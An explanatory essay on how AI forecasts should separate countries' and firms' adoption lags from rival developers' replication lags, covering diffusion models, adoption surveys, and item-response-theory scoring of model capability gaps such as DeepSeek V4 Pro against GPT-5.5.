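# Adoption Lags and Frontier Replication Lags in AI Forecasts

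## Deciding which delay a forecast is about

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. A replication lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on one of these delays. For instance, a forecast of how soon AI will raise a country's output depends on the adoption lag, while a forecast of how long the company with the best model will keep its lead depends on the replication lag. People describe both with words like "lag", "gap" and "behind", so it is easy to use an estimate of one in a forecast that needs the other.

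The adoption lag and the frontier replication lag were very different for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It had users in virtually every country within days, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. Rivals needed months or longer to match the leading models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and at one point by 14. Meanwhile, firms are still working out how to use the technology. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and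 nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Start, stop and unit

For an adoption lag, which is usually given in years, the clock starts when somebody invents the technology, in whatever country that happens, and stops at the earliest known use in the country being studied. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, explain the lag by the one-time cost of bringing a new production method into a country. Someone pays this cost when the expected profit covers it, so a higher cost means a longer lag. The lag does not measure how many units the country buys afterward. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a later version of this approach to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

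An adoption lag ends at first use, even if almost nobody else in the country follows. Intensity of use is how much a country, firm or person uses a technology once it has arrived. Economists also express this as a delay, the usage lag, which is how many years earlier the leading country (normally the US) used a technology as much as a given country does now. In an example from Fink and colleagues, Vietnam had as many personal computers per head in 1994 as the US had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years.

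For a replication lag, the clock starts when one developer reaches a level of capability and stops when a rival reaches the same level. The unit is a pair of developers at one level. If T_A(c) is the date on which developer A first reached capability c, then the replication lag of rival B at that level is

T_B(c) − T_A(c)

and it can take a different value for every c. The highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date is the frontier. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and a developer trying to match it is a follower.

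In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. For the backward-looking gap, c is the follower's present level, and the gap is how long ago the frontier was at that level. Anyone with test results can estimate it, because both the frontier and the follower have already reached c. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level, so estimating it requires a forecast. Most published gaps are backward-looking, and most cover only released models, since outsiders can seldom test unreleased ones. Below, "frontier" means the released frontier unless the text explicitly includes unreleased models.

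The delays differ because users and makers need different things. WIPO distinguishes the spread of a technology from the spread of the know-how behind it, and observes that a farmer can apply a new fertilizer without understanding its chemistry. A company that wants to make the fertilizer does need to understand the chemistry.

### Countries and firms

Adoption and replication lags can each apply to countries or to firms, which makes four cases. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) tracks adoption by firms, using a US Census Bureau survey of whether businesses used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) covers replication by countries, estimating how long inventors take to build on a breakthrough that originated in a given country. Building on an invention is a looser standard than matching a product's performance,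 but this measure covers far more countries than any comparison of AI models can.

| | By country | By firm |
|---|---|---|
| Using | WIPO reports users of ChatGPT in virtually every country within days of its release. | Tabarrok reports a rise in the share of US businesses using AI from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. |
| Reproducing | WIPO finds that US inventors build on an Indian breakthrough in three years on average, and Indian inventors in 11. | scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, stood where the American frontier had stood four to five months earlier. |

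The Indian figure is odd because India, where the invention appeared, takes almost four times as long to build on it as a country on the other side of the world. Being close to an invention evidently matters less than having the laboratories and engineers to develop it. Knowing one of the four numbers isn't enough to work out the others. For example, you can't tell from when a country first used ChatGPT how many of its firms have found a use for it.

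### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Most measured gaps between AI developers concern performance, or how long the follower's model takes to match the leader's scores on some set of tests. The size of the gap depends on the tests. scaling01 judged Kimi K3 comparable to the American frontier in coding, but on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Equal scores also don't show how the follower caught up. One possible method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. scaling01 notes that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has several times traced such attempts to Chinese labs, though how much distillation takes place and how much it helps remain unknown.

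In a stricter sense, replication means recreating the method. A developer that knows how the leader built its model can repeat the work, vary it and go on to the next model. Outsiders can rarely tell when a developer has reached this point. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, but kept the training recipe secret. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described how it had trained it. A rival thus reached comparable performance in about four months, but nobody can tell from the scores whether DeepSeek had found OpenAI's method or another that works about as well.

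The third meaning is obtaining the same model by copying its weights, the trained parameters that determine what it does. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the delay is the download time. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer, so copying it requires a theft or a leak. A copy provides the leader's capability as of one date, but its holder still needs chips to run it and has learned only part of what it takes to build the successor. In the notation above, copying can bring the lag close to zero at one level of c and leave it almost unchanged at the next. A copied model therefore matters much more to a forecast about a cyberattack next month, where it is as good as one the attacker developed, than to a forecast about who will lead in three years.

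### Jet airliners, and which delay is longer

Countries took up the jet airliner quickly, but most have never learned to build its engines. Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic in October 1958. Air India received its first 707 in February 1960, 16 months later. India's government approved a jet engine of its own, the Kaveri, in 1989 to power a light fighter, the Tejas. When the Tejas entered squadron service in 2016, it flew on engines from General Electric. China took delivery of its first 707s in 1973. Fifty years later, in May 2023, the Chinese-built C919 airliner carried its first paying passengers, on engines from CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran.

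To fly jets, an airline needs money, pilots, long runways and a manufacturer willing to sell to it, which Boeing was eager to do. It does not need to know how to cast a turbine blade.

But replication was fairly quick among the few countries that could build such engines. The British Comet entered passenger service in May 1952, the Soviet Tu-104 in September 1956 and the American 707 in 1958, each with domestic engines. A forecaster in 1952 should have predicted a delay of about four years for the first follower, but the average country still has not built such an airliner.

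With AI in firms, the order has been reversed. Rival developers catch up with a given model in months, while most executives saw no effect on productivity after three years. So neither delay is reliably longer, and a short delay of one kind is weak evidence that the other will be short, because their causes are largely different. Use of a technology spreads fast where suppliers want to sell it and the supporting infrastructure exists. WIPO attributes ChatGPT's fast spread to the existing internet, and the slow spread of electric vehicles to the charging networks that countries had to build first. Replication depends on know-how, skilled people and, for AI, computing power.

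The delays do merge if the leader refuses to sell, because a country then cannot use the technology until somebody else reproduces or steals it.

### Five choices

1. Name the event, in terms that somebody could later check.
2. Name the actor who has to bring it about.
3. Fix the date on which the clock starts.
4. Fix the threshold that stops it.
5. Decide whether the first follower matters, or the average one, or the last.

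A forecast usually concerns use if the actor could bring about the event with a product bought, rented or downloaded from someone else, and reproduction otherwise. A hospital can shorten its waiting lists with a rented model, so a forecast about waiting lists needs an adoption lag. A developer cannot take the lead in AI that way, so a forecast about taking the lead needs a replication lag.

The choice of starting date can change the measured lag by decades. Fink and colleagues count passenger aviation from the first powered flight in 1903 and find an average adoption lag of 28 years. India's lag was 16 months if counted from the first 707 service. Both figures are correct, but they measure the adoption of different inventions. The same problem arises with AI on a smaller scale. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company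 launched it on April 7, according to scaling01, who uses the later date. The six weeks between those dates are a large share of any lag that lasts only a few months.

The threshold for counting a business as an AI adopter causes at least as much trouble. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) gives 55.9 percent for the payments index of the company Ramp that month, and notes that the index covers the US businesses in Ramp's own transaction sample. He also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organization. The Census figures are far lower. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts them up to October 2026, when 40.7 percent of firms with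 at least 250 staff, and a smaller share of smaller firms, had used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok notes that measured use jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent in November 2025 because the Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function. A forecaster could misread that jump as a burst of adoption.

The measured lag between AI models also depends on the threshold used. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall capability was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months, while its ability in cyberattacks was similar to that of one from February 2026, a lag of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 only on cyber tasks, and even there the lag varied from four months on narrow tasks to seven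 on longer simulated operations.

The delay also depends on the choice of follower. In Fink and colleagues' estimates for passenger aviation, the fastest tenth of countries began within about six years of 1903, the median country took 24 years, and the slowest tenth took 53 or more, so the average of 28 years describes few countries well.

### Five forecasts

| Forecast | Actor | Clock starts | Clock stops | Follower | Delay to estimate |
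|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity | Firms, in proportion to their output | A model able to do the work goes on sale | Output per hour rises | Average | Time to intensive use |
| A lab keeps its lead | Rival developers | The leader's model first works, released or not | A rival's model reaches that level | First | Replication lag |
| Criminals misuse a downloadable model | Developers that publish weights | A closed model reaches the dangerous level | The weights of an equal model go online | First | Replication lag, plus the time to first misuse |
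| A state's armed forces use AI | That state | The capability exists somewhere | Units use it in operations | The named state | Quickest route of access, plus integration |
| Poorer countries catch up in AI use | Countries, or the people in them | The leading country reaches a level of use | A poorer country reaches the same level | Last, or the whole spread | Usage lag |

For a productivity gain, the adoption lag has already passed in the countries that contribute most to world output. The open question is how long firms take to go from executives using AI for an hour and a half a week to reorganizing work around it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent on average over the next three years, though most had seen no effect in the previous three. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey of November 2025 to February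 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment. Both surveys closed before the stronger models of spring 2026 came out, so I think they show that AI's effects started slowly but are a poor guide to how fast later effects will come.

A forecast about a lab's lead should use the gap to its nearest rival in any country, rather than the seven-month average gap between China and the US. On one popular index of model quality, scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on practically the same trajectory in July 2026, and Google behind the leading Chinese models. An American lab that assumed the national lead was its own would have overlooked a competitor in the same city. The forecast should also count the lead from when the leader's model first works, because a lab can use a model in its own research before releasing it.

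Misuse of a downloadable model depends on when the first developer publishes weights at the dangerous level, and hardly at all on what the typical open-weight developer can do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's closed model, which was released in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but didn't publish its weights until November. In October it could still monitor users and cut them off. Once the weights were public, nobody could recall the model, and anyone with the skill could remove its safeguards. The lag for this forecast is therefore the five months from June to November, rather than the four months between the two models' release dates.

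The threshold should also fit the harm. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A forecast about hacking should start from the longer lag reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The delay is longer still if the worry is an attacker with only a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

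Military use is the hardest of the five to place, because a state may have several ways to get hold of a capability. An ally of the leader can buy it. A state that the leader refuses to supply can develop its own, steal the weights, or wait for any developer in the world to publish an equal model. The delay is then roughly

min(buy, develop, steal, download) + integration

where integration covers secure networks, testing, training and changes in doctrine. The Tejas took the first route for its engine while the Kaveri was still on the test stand. A replication lag enters only if buying is impossible, and even then it may be some other country's developer that does the replicating. The second term can easily exceed the first. A forecaster should also decide early whether a trial in one unit counts, since armed forces try out many things that they never field.

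An adoption lag is most misleading about inequality in AI use. By that measure, countries were almost equal within days of ChatGPT's release. Yet WIPO finds that use rises with national income, and that many low-income countries remain at an early stage because they lack internet access, data centers and skills. The link with income is loose, and India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines use generative AI far more than their incomes would predict. A usage lag captures these differences.

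It is unclear from past technologies whether the lag will shrink. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies have used the average technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, but 4G mobile networks at 135 percent of the advanced level. However, the 4G figure measures how many people live within reach of a network, including those who cannot afford a phone. A similar measure for AI would count everyone with an internet connection.

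## Estimating how long countries take to begin using a technology

The average adoption lags of about four decades are estimated from fitted curves, not from records of when each country first used a technology. For most technologies, the only figures that cover many countries are yearly totals, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones, and these often start years after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn developed a method that infers the year a country began using a technology from the shape of these totals over time. Later estimates, including those by Fink and colleagues at WIPO, use the same method, so a forecaster who quotes any of them relies on its assumptions.

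### Why a country waits

In the model, a technology is a series of production methods, each with its own machine. Tractors from 1920 and 1950 represent two methods within one technology. New methods keep appearing somewhere in the world, and the productivity of the newest method grows at a steady rate γ.

Whoever pays the one-time cost of bringing a method into a country becomes the only supplier of that machine there, and the profits from that position have to cover the cost. A bigger market raises profits and cost in the same proportion, so by assumption it does not bring the technology any sooner. But time does, because a method gets cheaper to introduce as the world's best methods pull further ahead of it. Each method therefore waits until it is old enough to be worth introducing. In a steadily growing economy the wait is the same for every method:

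D = [(μ − 1) / (γϑ)] × ln(1 + b)

Here b stands for the country's barriers to adoption, which multiply the cost by 1 + b. The cost falls at rate ϑ as a method drops behind the best one, and μ is higher when methods are poor substitutes for each other. With no barriers, b is zero and the country adopts at once. If barriers quadruple the cost instead of doubling it, the lag doubles, because ln 4 is twice ln 2.

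A technology invented in year τ first reaches a country in year τ + D, where D is the adoption lag. From then on, the newest version the country uses is always D years old. This constant lag is a strong assumption, because a country may lower its barriers to adoption while the technology is spreading. If it does, Comin and Hobijn expect the estimate to lean toward the lag at the time the technology arrived.

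### Getting the lag from a curve

After arrival, methods pile up. By year t, the country has t − D − τ years' worth of them. In the model, producers benefit from having more methods to choose from, but the benefit shrinks as the number grows. Use therefore climbs steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend. For one technology in one country, the equation is

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − D − τ) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

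- m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, for example tons of shipping or number of computers.
- y is the logarithm of the country's total output, because a larger economy uses more of everything.
- y − l is the logarithm of output per worker. It stands in for wages, which make production more expensive.
- β₁ sets the height of the curve and differs between countries.
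- β₂ is a time trend and β₃ measures how strongly demand responds to price. Both are specific to the technology and the same in every country.
- α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3, and μ is set at 1.3.
- ε is whatever the equation fails to explain.

Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to American data, which gave them β₂ and β₃ for each technology. They then used those two values for every other country, leaving only β₁ and D to estimate. The lag D is inside the logarithm, so it changes how sharply the curve bends. A country that uses the technology less intensively has a lower β₁, which shifts the whole curve down without changing its shape.

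Suppose somebody invents a technology in 1900. It reaches one country in 1910 (D = 10) and another in 1940 (D = 40). The term ln(t − D − τ) then takes these values:

| | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 1910 | ln 40 = 3.69 | ln 90 = 4.50 |
| Arrival in 1940 | ln 10 = 2.30 | ln 60 = 4.09 |
| Difference | 1.39 | 0.41 |

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) reports average parameters that can be used to quantify these differences. Under those parameters, the early adopter uses about 6.7 times as much of the technology as an otherwise identical late adopter in 1950, and about 1.7 times as much in 2000.

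A third country might also get the technology in 1910 but use so much less of it that it is level with the late country in 1950. The two would look the same in data from that year alone. By 2000, the late country would have closed most of its gap with the first country, while the third country's gap would be unchanged. The method depends on this difference in paths. It also needs data from the early part of the curve, where it bends, because by 2000 the log term is rising by 1.7 percent a year in the late country and 1.1 percent in the first, and ordinary noise can hide a difference that small.

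Comin and Hobijn use the tonnage of steam and motor merchant ships to estimate that the US adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan used more of these ships than Argentina, but its estimated date is later because its curve was still climbing more steeply. Yet Mitsubishi was running steamers between Yokohama and Shanghai in 1875. The estimated year is when Japanese shipping as a whole would have had to start to follow the model's curve, and it can fall decades after the first ship. The model also fits Japan badly because it cannot represent the destruction of the merchant fleet in the Second World War.

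### Three averages, one method

| Estimate | Technologies | Countries | Mean lag (years) | Median | Standard deviation | Country-technology pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn, 2008 draft | 15 | 166 | 47 | 35 | 39 | 65% |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 | 37 | 35 | 65% |
| WIPO, 2026 | 31 | 139 | 41 | 36 | 35 | 57% |

The 2010 published version of Comin and Hobijn's paper reports a lower mean of 45 years. The three studies' averages are close, but this is weak confirmation because the studies share a method and much of their data. In each, a minority of very long lags pulls the mean above the median.

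Comin and Hobijn started with 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept 836. They discarded an estimate if it was too imprecise or put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Some estimates failed because the data were noisy, and others because the series began long after adoption. In a few African countries, decolonization or civil war had made the curve bend the wrong way. Comin and Hobijn suspect that the missing estimates make poor countries look quicker to adopt technologies than they were, because the old, slowly adopted technologies are most often missing there.

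The estimates can also err in the other direction. The equation cannot place a technology's arrival after the first year of data, because that would require taking the logarithm of a negative number. WIPO dates tractors from 1892 and estimates a lag of 69 years for both the median country and the country at the 99th percentile. For fertilizer, dated from 1910, both figures are 51 years. All these lags end in 1961, when the UN's standard agricultural statistics begin, so they probably reflect the start of the data more than when farmers began using the technology. Leaving out tractors would lower the overall average by only about two years, but anyone using the lag for a single technology should check when its data start.

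Comin and Mestieri went further than the earlier paper by separating intensity of use from everything else in β₁. They found that countries had converged in how soon they began using a technology but diverged in how intensively they used it. Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach others. For one invented in 1980, the figures are 11 and 15. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55 percent of the Western level to about 25 percent. The lags barely changed when they allowed the bend of the curve to differ between countries, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation above 0.9. By their account, slow arrival explains a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains the twentieth. A forecaster who looked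 only at first use would have expected the income gap to close, because the lags were converging.

### A base rate for a new technology

WIPO reports that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match WIPO's own estimates. Only two of the 31 technologies, 3G and 4G mobile networks, were invented after 2000, and their average lags are seven and two years. The figure is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

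The lags for individual technologies are more useful to a forecaster than either summary. These come from WIPO's estimates, in years:

| Technology and date of invention | Mean | Fastest tenth of countries | Median | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1876 | 51 | 1 | 54 | 92 |
| Cars, 1885 | 39 | 12 | 34 | 66 |
| Solar power, 1954 | 56 | 39 | 59 | 65 |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
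| Wind power, 1978 | 23 | 13 | 25 | 33 |
| Internet, 1983 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 4G networks, 2009 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

(The negative lag is possible because WIPO, like Comin and Hobijn, accepts arrival dates up to ten years before the invention. For a technology with a two-year average, that tolerance is several times larger than the thing it is meant to estimate.)

Much of a long adoption lag can be time that all countries spent waiting for a product worth buying. The fastest tenth of countries took up to 11 years to adopt personal computers, and the median country took only three years longer. So a forecast that starts when a product goes on sale should use the gap between the first countries and the country in question. The median country adopted wind power 12 years after the fastest tenth, and cars 22 years after.

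It also helps to identify the kind of technology before considering the country, because in Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18 percent. An AI service that runs in a web browser is similar to the internet and 4G. A driverless taxi is closer to cars and wind power because it needs vehicles, mapped roads, maintenance depots and a license.

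Extrapolating the historical trend is less reliable. For a technology invented in 2022, WIPO's regression over all its technologies gives a typical lag of about eight years, but its regression for technologies invented since 1990, which rests on three generations of mobile networks, gives about a year and a half. Separate long-run trends for the two groups of countries give a 2022 invention a lag of ten years in advanced economies and eight in developing ones, although WIPO finds that advanced economies still adopt first in actual cases. The trend lines have crossed because the one for developing economies was falling faster.

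Adjustments for a particular country should come from recent technologies, because its record from a century ago is a poor guide to how fast it will take up AI. Comin and Hobijn estimate that passenger aviation reached Sub-Saharan Africa 22 years later than the average country, but that the newest technologies in their data arrived only one or two years later. Latin America was quicker than average to adopt technologies invented before 1950 and slower to adopt later ones. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often had longer lags than Sub-Saharan Africa for early technologies, but they have adopted inventions since 1950 about as fast as the rich countries.

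### When generative AI arrived

WIPO measures generative AI's arrival time from ChatGPT's release and gets a figure of days. This figure is not comparable with the fitted lags in the same chapter, although the chapter presents both as times to a first recorded adoption. Generative AI is not one of the 31 technologies, and the "days" figure is based on people in a country having opened ChatGPT. Comparable evidence for steamships would be the first steamer to fly a country's flag, which in Japan came well before the fitted date.

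Nobody can yet calculate a fitted lag for generative AI. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten yearly observations for each country, and AI chatbots will not have that many until the early 2030s.

The starting date is also a problem, because WIPO dates different technologies from different kinds of event. For solar power it uses a laboratory cell from 1954, for electric cars a General Motors prototype from 1973, and for 3G and 4G the first commercial service. ChatGPT's release resembles the mobile launches. If WIPO had instead dated generative AI from an early working model, as it did electric cars, it could have used GPT-2, which OpenAI described in February 2019 and which could already write passable paragraphs. That choice would add almost four years to every country's lag.

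Even so, the arrival was very fast. WIPO reports that the US accounted for more than 70 percent of traffic to generative AI at launch, around 25 percent within a month, and near 20 percent later. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had about 500 million users a month. A stricter test than one person having opened it would therefore lengthen the lag to weeks or months in most countries, which is still shorter than the lag for any technology in the table above.

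However, the number does not apply to every AI product. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China at launch, and people there had to get around the restriction to use it. A forecast that depends on lawful or large-scale use needs the date when a supplier opens the service in that country or a local substitute appears.

### What stays slow

A technology can be present for a long time before it changes much. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) cites a study of cotton mills around 1910, when many countries used the same spindles and looms. How intensively the mills used them accounted for most of the difference in productivity. The survey also reports that Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990 matched the US level of 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the US had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

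The internet took six years to reach the average country in WIPO's estimates, yet developing economies have used it only about 44 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Access to new networks is also unequal at first. WIPO notes that 74 percent of Europeans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 12 percent of Africans. But use can sometimes spread faster in countries that adopt a technology later. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process.

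For AI, the broadest figures on use by people come from Microsoft's AI User Share, an estimate of the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that this share rose from 16.3 percent worldwide in the second half of 2025 to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 18.8 percent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's September release. So more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, about four in five working-age people were not using generative AI.

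The gap between rich and poor countries is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* put use at 24.7 percent in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South in the second half of that year. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures in IT之家's report were 28.8 and 16.2 percent. If the South's share kept rising at that pace, it would reach the North's present level in a little under four years. That estimate is a rough guide to scale rather than a forecast, because the spread of a technology usually speeds up before it slows down, but the estimate is still far longer than the lag to first use.

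The User Share has weaknesses that matter most for poor countries. Microsoft starts from anonymized activity on its own platforms and scales it up to each country's working-age population, so the result depends heavily on the scaling wherever few people use Microsoft's products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out two more problems. Microsoft counts only people above a minimum level of activity, but that minimum covers everything they do on the tracked platforms, with no separate minimum for AI. A heavy computer user who tried a chatbot once may therefore count as an AI user. Microsoft also assigns the regional average to countries where it has too little data, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values that can't be used to compare them with each other. Microsoft acknowledges that the metric is imperfect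 but calls it the strongest available across countries.

OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* instead divides the number of unique monthly visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by population. This measure avoids scaling from Microsoft's platforms, but it misses AI built into other software, which is how many office workers encounter AI.

Neither measure captures how much each user uses AI. Total use per head is the share of people who use AI multiplied by the average use per user. If every user doubled their use next quarter, the User Share would stay the same. A forecast of electricity demand or output that tracked only the number of users would miss most of the change.

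Official surveys of firms have the same limitation, because a company counts as an adopter whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. The US Census survey covers employers of all sizes and put use at around 18 percent in late 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with ten or more staff once a year and asks whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and machine learning. In 2025, 20 percent did, up from 13.5 percent the year before. National figures ranged from 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, although suppliers sell the same products throughout the EU's single market.

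Eurostat's list of AI technologies predates ChatGPT. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, 8 percent of EU firms and 24 percent of Danish firms already counted as AI users. Anyone who uses Eurostat's figures to measure an adoption lag from November 2022 will therefore attribute earlier AI adoption to generative AI.

### What "begin" and "use" mean in each source

| Source | What counts as beginning | What counts as use |
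|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn; Comin and Mestieri | The year in which a fitted curve starts | The quantity of machines or output |
| WIPO, fitted lags | The same | The same, except that for mobile networks it is the number of people within reach of a signal |
| WIPO, on ChatGPT | The first users in a country | Opening the product |
| Microsoft | No starting date | Using a generative AI product at some point in the period |
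| OECD | No starting date | Visiting one of three chatbot websites in a month |
| US Census Bureau | No starting date | Any use by the business in the previous two weeks |
| Eurostat | No starting date | Use of at least one listed AI technology by a firm with ten or more staff |

The most common mistake is to put numbers from different rows on one scale. In a single passage, WIPO's *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* says that steamships took 117 years to achieve "global adoption", that 4G took two, and that ChatGPT reached 500 million users within months. The first two numbers are averages of fitted lags, so many countries had still not adopted the technology after that many years. WIPO estimates that the slowest tenth of countries took 180 years or more to adopt steam and motor ships. The third number counts people, whatever country they live in. The fitted lags alone show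 that technologies are arriving faster, but dividing 117 years by a few months does not give a meaningful rate of acceleration.

A second mistake is to treat a country's first use of a technology as a measure of its economic effect. Someone modeling AI's contribution to growth in Nigeria could use the 41-year average and conclude that nothing will happen until the 2060s, or use the few days in which ChatGPT arrived and assume that the gains have already begun. Both numbers measure how long a technology takes to arrive, but the model requires an estimate of how intensity of use will change over time. The slow rise in Microsoft's figures and the internet's record in developing economies are better starting points for that estimate.

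Comparisons between countries are unreliable when the figures come from different surveys. Much of the gap between Denmark's 42 percent and the Census figure of 18 percent for American firms may come from how the surveys were done, so it may not mean that American firms are years behind. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, which use AI less and make up most of the American total. It also counts tools such as speech recognition, which an American manager might not think of as AI. Microsoft's figures treat both countries alike, but they cover people rather than firms, so they cannot show how the firms compare. To estimate a usage lag between Danish and American firms, a forecaster would need answers to the same question from firms of the same size in both countries, over enough years to find when the leading country had the other's current rate of use.

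## Measuring how far a rival developer is behind

A usage lag for computers is easy to calculate because computers can be counted. The same arithmetic gives the lag between two AI developers, which is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. But capability has no natural unit, so someone first has to turn test results into a score. The procedure has four steps.

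1. Choose a set of tasks, preferably before seeing any results.
2. Give the tasks to old and new models from both developers, and put all the models on one scale.
3. Find the date on which the frontier first reached the follower's score.
4. Subtract that date from the release date of the follower's model.

Most of the disagreement between published lags comes from the choice of tasks and from what counts as "reached" in step 3.

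### Putting models on one scale

The percentage of tasks a model solves is a poor scale, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. Item response theory, a method from exam research, handles both problems by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI (2026) uses the simplest version, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

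p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model solves a task half the time when θ equals δ, 73 percent of the time when θ is one unit higher than δ, and 27 percent of the time when θ is one unit lower.

A computer estimates θ and δ by searching for the values that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures. A model gets a high θ by solving tasks that most other models fail, and a task gets a high δ if only strong models solve it. Not every model has to be tested on every task, as long as the models have enough tasks in common.

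The formula uses only the difference between θ and δ, so adding 100 to every θ and every δ changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a gap expressed as a percentage depends on where the zero was set.

Under the formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), also equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds is the same for easy and hard tasks. This is unrealistic for a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, because a single θ cannot represent both. CAISI limits the problem by giving equal weight to each of five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

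The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses for most of its lag estimates, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)). The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

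### DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI converted its θ values to a scale similar to chess ratings. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 on this scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28.

By CAISI's conversion, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the conversion as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which makes the ratio 14. The two rules differ only by rounding. For single tasks, they imply roughly the following:

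| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | over 99% |

The ratio does not apply to a benchmark's average score. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and V4 Pro solved 32 percent, an odds ratio of only about five. The average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

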